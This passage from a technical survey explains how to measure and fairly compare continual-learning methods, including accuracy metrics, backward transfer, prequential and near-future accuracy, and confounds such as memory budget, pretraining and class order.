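Plain training and elastic weight consolidation benefited from repetition only when the loss left out classes absent from the current stage. With an ordinary softmax over all classes, occasional repetition did not cure their recency bias. Their accuracy collapsed, and they forgot a class more the longer it had been absent. If a class has a 15% chance of appearing in each stage, about one absence in 25 lasts more than 20 stages.

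Unequal repetition lowered accuracy by at most about two points for nearly every method. However, the classes in a stage always had equal numbers of images. Tscheschner and colleagues did not test what happens when the number of images per class also varies within a stage.

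## Which accuracy should be reported, and when should it be measured?

A study of class-incremental learning that reports only one number should usually report the final accuracy on a test set with the same number of images in each class. That number does not show which classes the network has forgotten or how well it performed during training, so a good study also reports accuracy per class and accuracy over the course of training. Data-stream researchers instead test the network on each arriving example before training on it. If the stream is sorted by class, a learner that ignores the images can reach nearly 100% accuracy on this measure by repeating the previous label.

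### Four scores from one table

Suppose two learners, A and B, receive three equally large groups of classes. The table gives invented accuracies on each group so far.

| After training on | A: groups 1, 2, 3 | A: average | B: groups 1, 2, 3 | B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Group 2 | 80%, 90% | 85% | 74%, 66% | 70% |
| Group 3 | 50%, 50%, 80% | 60% | 64%, 62%, 72% | 66% |

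The final average accuracy is 60% for A and 66% for B. Average incremental accuracy also counts the earlier rows. If $A_k$ is the average after group $k$, it is

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} A_k$$

This gives 78.3% for A and 68.7% for B, so A now leads by almost ten points. The lead comes from the early rows, where there were few classes to choose between. Group 1 appears in every row and has 61% of the weight in $\bar{A}$, while group 3 has 11%. This weighting may suit a system that people use throughout the stream, but it makes $\bar{A}$ less informative about the final network.

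Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined backward transfer as the average change in a group's accuracy since the network first learned it:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(a_{T,j} - a_{j,j}\big)$$

Backward transfer is −40 points for A and −5 for B. Forgetting is measured from the best past accuracy. It is 40 points for A, the same drop with the opposite sign, and 7 for B, because B's accuracy on group 1 rose to 74% before falling to 64%. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, prefer the best past accuracy because backward transfer misses such temporary gains.

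They also proposed a score called intransigence, which measures failure to learn new material. They train a reference network on all the data so far, then subtract the learner's accuracy on the newest group from the reference network's accuracy on that group. If the reference network scores 85% on group 3, A's intransigence is 5 points and B's is 13, so B forgets less than A but also learns less.

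Published methods swap ranks in the same way. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, iCaRL had almost the same average incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 20 groups as FOSTER, which expands its network for each group and then compresses it again (63.5% and 63.4%). FOSTER's final accuracy was 49.4%, over four points higher than iCaRL's. *LibContinual* reports a clearer reversal in single-pass tests on CIFAR-100. iCaRL had a final accuracy of 16.2%, compared with 12.9% for API, a method that adapts the network's structure, but API had the higher average incremental accuracy, 26.3% to 19.7%.

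A study needs to print the formulas for these measures because papers use the names differently. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use "average accuracy" to mean the final average, while Zhou and colleagues use it to mean the average incremental accuracy. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) defines "backward transfer" as the plain average of the entries below the table's diagonal, which would give A a score of 60% instead of −40 points. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reverses the sign and reports "negative backward transfer", so A would score +40.

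When groups contain different numbers of classes, their average accuracy needs to be weighted, as Masana and colleagues note. If a network scores 80% on a first group of 50 classes and 20% on a second group of five, the plain average is 50%, but weighting by the number of classes gives 74.5%. The scores would also change if the test set included all future classes from the start, as in CORe50, or if accuracy were divided by that of an offline network, as in the ExStream experiments.

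### Accuracy per class

A final accuracy of 60% on ten classes could mean 60% on each, or 100% on six and zero on four. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, warns that averages over tasks can hide similar differences. Tamajo and colleagues found that the differences between classes can be very large even with equal storage. A study with hundreds of classes can at least report the accuracy on the worst class and the average over the worst tenth.

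The test set should also contain the same number of examples of each class, unless the aim is to predict performance on a particular unbalanced stream. Suppose a wildlife camera's test set has 900 photos of foxes, 90 of deer and 10 of lynxes. A classifier that always predicts "fox" scores 90%. Averaging the three per-class accuracies gives 33%, the same score it would get on a balanced test set. This average weights the classes equally, but the lynx accuracy is still imprecise because each of the ten lynx photos changes it by ten percentage points.

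A change in the class mix can also be mistaken for a change in the network. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that the overall error rate changes with the class mix whenever a classifier makes more errors on some classes than on others. If a network recognises 95% of foxes and 50% of lynxes, its accuracy is 90.5% on a stream with nine foxes per lynx. When the two species become equally common, its accuracy falls to 72.5%, although the network has forgotten nothing.

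### Testing between groups

Testing only at the end of each group misses the stability gap, the temporary drop in accuracy on earlier classes after new data arrives. If accuracy on foxes falls from 80% to 20% while the camera is learning deer and then recovers to 78%, these tests show a loss of only two percentage points. Anyone using the camera during the drop would have had a much worse classifier.

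Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggested adding rows to the accuracy table by testing more often, even after every example. Each column then becomes a learning curve for one group. *Improving Online Continual Learning Performance and Stability with Temporal Ensembles* (2023) uses the term "continual evaluation" for testing during training on each group as well as after it. Average anytime accuracy is the average of these measurements over the whole stream.

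Frequent testing requires a lot of computation. A single pass through CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images in mini-batches of ten takes 5,000 updates, so running all 10,000 test images after each update would require 50 million predictions. Testing after every hundredth update would require only 500,000, but it can miss short drops in accuracy. Using a small, balanced sample of test images allows more frequent tests with the same amount of computation, but makes each accuracy estimate noisier.

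### Prequential accuracy

Prequential accuracy needs no separate test set. When an example arrives, the learner predicts its class, then receives the correct label and trains on the example. After $t$ examples, the score is

$$P_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers often average over a recent window instead of the whole stream. Since the learner predicts each example before training on it, it can't raise its score by memorising that example. The score tracks how well the learner handles what is arriving now, which is what a spam filter or a fraud detector mostly needs. Classes that have stopped arriving no longer affect new predictions' scores, however badly the network has forgotten them.

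Sorting examples by class can inflate prequential accuracy. In a stream of ten classes with 100 examples each, sorted by class, a rule that always repeats the last label makes only ten errors. It gets the first example wrong, having no earlier label to repeat, and errs again at each of the nine changes of class. Its prequential accuracy is therefore 99%, although it has learned nothing about the images. If its last label is then fixed for a balanced final test, it predicts the tenth class every time and scores 10%. Its prequential accuracy would also be about 10% if the same 1,000 examples arrived in random order.

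A neural network can approximate this rule through recency bias. In the earlier example of a classifier with only bias terms, ten examples of one class raised that class's probability to 86%. Class-balanced mini-batches counteract recency bias, so on a sorted stream they can lower prequential accuracy while raising accuracy on the final test.

### Streams of real photographs

In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) showed that this flaw also affects large streams in a realistic order. One has 460,000 photographs of 10,788 landmarks, ordered to simulate uploads to Wikimedia Commons. The other has 39 million photographs from Flickr, and the learner must identify which of about 700 regions each comes from. People often upload several pictures of one place together, so consecutive photographs tend to share a label.

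A "blind" classifier that repeated the last label scored 50% on the landmarks, where random guessing scored 0.01%. On the Flickr stream, predicting the most common of the last ten labels scored 17%, against 2% for the random baseline.

The researchers then built a network, OverAdapt, to exploit the same pattern. It trains only its output layer, on frozen pretrained features, and uses only the most recent images. The table compares it with two learners that train the whole network. "Online" is prequential accuracy, and "retention" is the final network's accuracy on separate test images from the entire stream.

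| Training images | Layers trained | Landmarks: online | Landmarks: retention | Flickr: online | Flickr: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent (OverAdapt) | Output layer | 82% | 5% | 27% | 1% |
| Most recent | All | 78% | 7% | 24% | 1% |
| Random from the past | All | 34% | 42% | 14% | 18% |

OverAdapt beat the best existing method on the landmarks by more than 30 points in online accuracy, yet it had forgotten almost everything. Its features came from a larger pretraining set than the other two learners' features did. This can't explain the pattern, because training the whole network on recent images gave nearly the same result.

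Hammoud and colleagues proposed near-future accuracy as a replacement. After training on example $t$, the learner predicts example $t+1+S$ instead of $t+1$. $S$ is the smallest shift at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, which keeps the test images as close in time to the training images as possible. $S$ was 256 images for the landmarks and 16,384 for Flickr. With the shift, accuracy on the landmarks fell by about 70 points for the learners trained on recent images but stayed about the same for those trained on random past images, which now scored highest.

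Hammoud and colleagues also tried batches that were half recent and half random. On the landmarks, models trained this way nearly matched those trained on fully random batches in near-future accuracy but retained less. Among the methods they compared, those that retained more also generally did better on near-future images. They conclude that much of the apparent conflict between adapting and remembering came from the old measure. Their evidence is from streams where the same places keep returning, so remembering a place helps a model recognise later photographs of it.

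Near-future accuracy does not work on a strictly class-incremental stream. In the sorted stream of ten classes, a shift of 99 means that every test example belongs to the next class, which the learner has never seen. The blind rule and a perfect learner would both score zero. Such streams need a separate test of the classes seen so far.

Even ordinary prequential testing assumes that each label arrives before the next prediction. This is often unrealistic, since a biologist, for example, might label a month of camera photos at once. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) found that online accuracy fell steadily as the delay grew. The paper connects this drop to bursts of images from the same class, because a learner can't copy a label it hasn't received yet.

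### Adaptation and retention in one experiment

Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, measured prequential performance and retention for methods from both research communities. They built two kinds of stream from MNIST:

- In the new-digits stream, the learner always had to decide whether a digit was odd or even. Each of five stages brought one new odd digit and one new even digit.
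- In the new-questions stream, every stage contained all ten digits, but the question changed. The learner had to decide whether a digit was even, greater than 4, a multiple of three, prime (counting 1) or between 2 and 5. The correct answer for the same image could therefore change.

The data-stream method was an adaptive random forest, a collection of decision trees that detects changes in the data and updates itself. The other three methods used a small neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units. The first trained only on the new images. The second added ten images, replayed from a memory of 500, to each mini-batch of ten new ones. The third, A-GEM, used stored images to adjust any update that would raise the loss on them. All four methods made a single pass over the images and received the same 30 features per image.

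Because some questions had unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, the researchers used Cohen's kappa instead of accuracy. If $p_o$ is the share of correct predictions and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A perfect classifier has a kappa of 1, and one that always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0. To measure adaptation, they calculated kappa over the last 1,000 predictions, starting afresh after each change. To measure retention, they tested the model at the end of each stage on all the stages so far. The table gives the average kappa over all these tests and the backward transfer, both averaged over ten runs with different orders.

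| Method | New digits: kappa | New digits: backward transfer | New questions: kappa | New questions: backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, no protection | 0.46 | −0.77 | 0.24 | −1.00 |
| Replay | 0.94 | −0.04 | 0.27 | −0.85 |
| A-GEM | 0.89 | −0.13 | 0.24 | −0.99 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.40 | −0.83 | 0.24 | −1.06 |

On the new digits, the unprotected network had the best prequential scores, with replay and A-GEM slightly behind. A study that used only those scores would have ranked that network first, even though it forgot most of the earlier digits. The random forest was more accurate on the first images after a change, but its prequential scores were lower overall. The networks were at a slight disadvantage on those first images because they updated only after every ten images.

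The random forest adapted best to the new questions, and replay adapted worst. Replay mixed images labeled for old questions with images labeled for the new one, so the network received contradictory labels. The low retention scores are less informative, because the learner isn't told which question a test image belongs to and so no classifier can answer all five correctly. A classifier that answered the current question perfectly and guessed on the earlier ones would average 0.33.

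Cossu and colleagues conclude that neither community's methods handle both goals and recommend reporting both kinds of score. Their experiment has only two possible answers throughout, so it does not measure the competition between old and new classes that class-balanced mini-batches address. The features also came from a model fitted to all of MNIST in advance, so every method had some information about digits that had not yet arrived.

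### What a fair comparison has to match

Changing the setup can alter a ranking as much as changing the measure. Each row below gives final accuracies for the same two methods under two setups.

| Change in setup | Methods | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal number of stored images → equal total memory | DER, iCaRL | 58.6%, 49.5% | 60.3%, 58.5% |
| One pass → five passes | Shared network, separate networks | 76%, 56% | 59%, 67% |
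| Classes grouped by dataset → grouped at random | RanPAC, iCaRL | 87.1%, 81.2% | 58.0%, 81.8% |

The memory results come from Zhou and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 split into ten groups. DER keeps an extra network for every group, each as large as 603 CIFAR images. With the same total space, iCaRL could store 7,431 images instead of 2,000, and DER's lead shrank from 9.1 points to 1.7. *LibContinual* also counts images, features and extra networks in megabytes. The size of the budget matters too. iCaRL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 35% with 4 megabytes to over 90% with 100, but 100 megabytes can hold about two-thirds of the training images.

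The number of replayed examples per update affects both balance and computation. A learner that adds 100 stored images to ten new ones processes 5.5 times as many images per update as one that adds ten. The number replayed can also change which retrieval rule looks best. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, randomised passes helped mainly when the learner replayed only eight images at a time.

Results from one training pass and from many should not be ranked together, because extra passes can help one method and harm another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato varied the number of passes on 20 tasks with rotated digits, and told the learner which task each image came from. They compared separate networks for each task with a single network that had a different input layer for each task but shared its other layers. More passes improved the separate networks but gave the shared network more time to overwrite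 what it had learned.

Methods given the same number of passes can still use different amounts of computation, because some do far more work per image. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) tested methods on a stream that kept moving while they trained, so slower methods had to skip images. Every method it considered did worse than simple replay. It concluded that the methods were not yet ready for real use, and equalising the amount of training data or the computation per step led to the same conclusion.

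Pretraining can outweigh all these differences. In *LibContinual*'s single-pass tests on CIFAR-100, the best method trained from scratch finished at 24.7% accuracy, while most of those with pretrained networks finished between 71% and 88%. A comparison of learning methods should start them all from the same network and check what that network has already learned. Zhou and colleagues excluded L2P from their ImageNet tests because its network had been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and would have had little left to learn.

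Finally, methods should be compared on the same classes, in the same order and groups. The last row of the table uses five datasets, including photographs, digits and clothes. RanPAC, which classifies with pretrained features, beat iCaRL by six points when each group came from one dataset, but fell 24 points behind it when *LibContinual* mixed the classes at random. Many studies, including Zhou and colleagues' survey, shuffle the classes with the same random seed, 1993. This makes their results comparable but ties them to one order. Masana and colleagues instead averaged their CIFAR-100 results over ten seeds, using the same ten for every method. They also chose each method's settings using only the data available at that stage, since tuning on the whole sequence would use information from classes that had not yet arrived.
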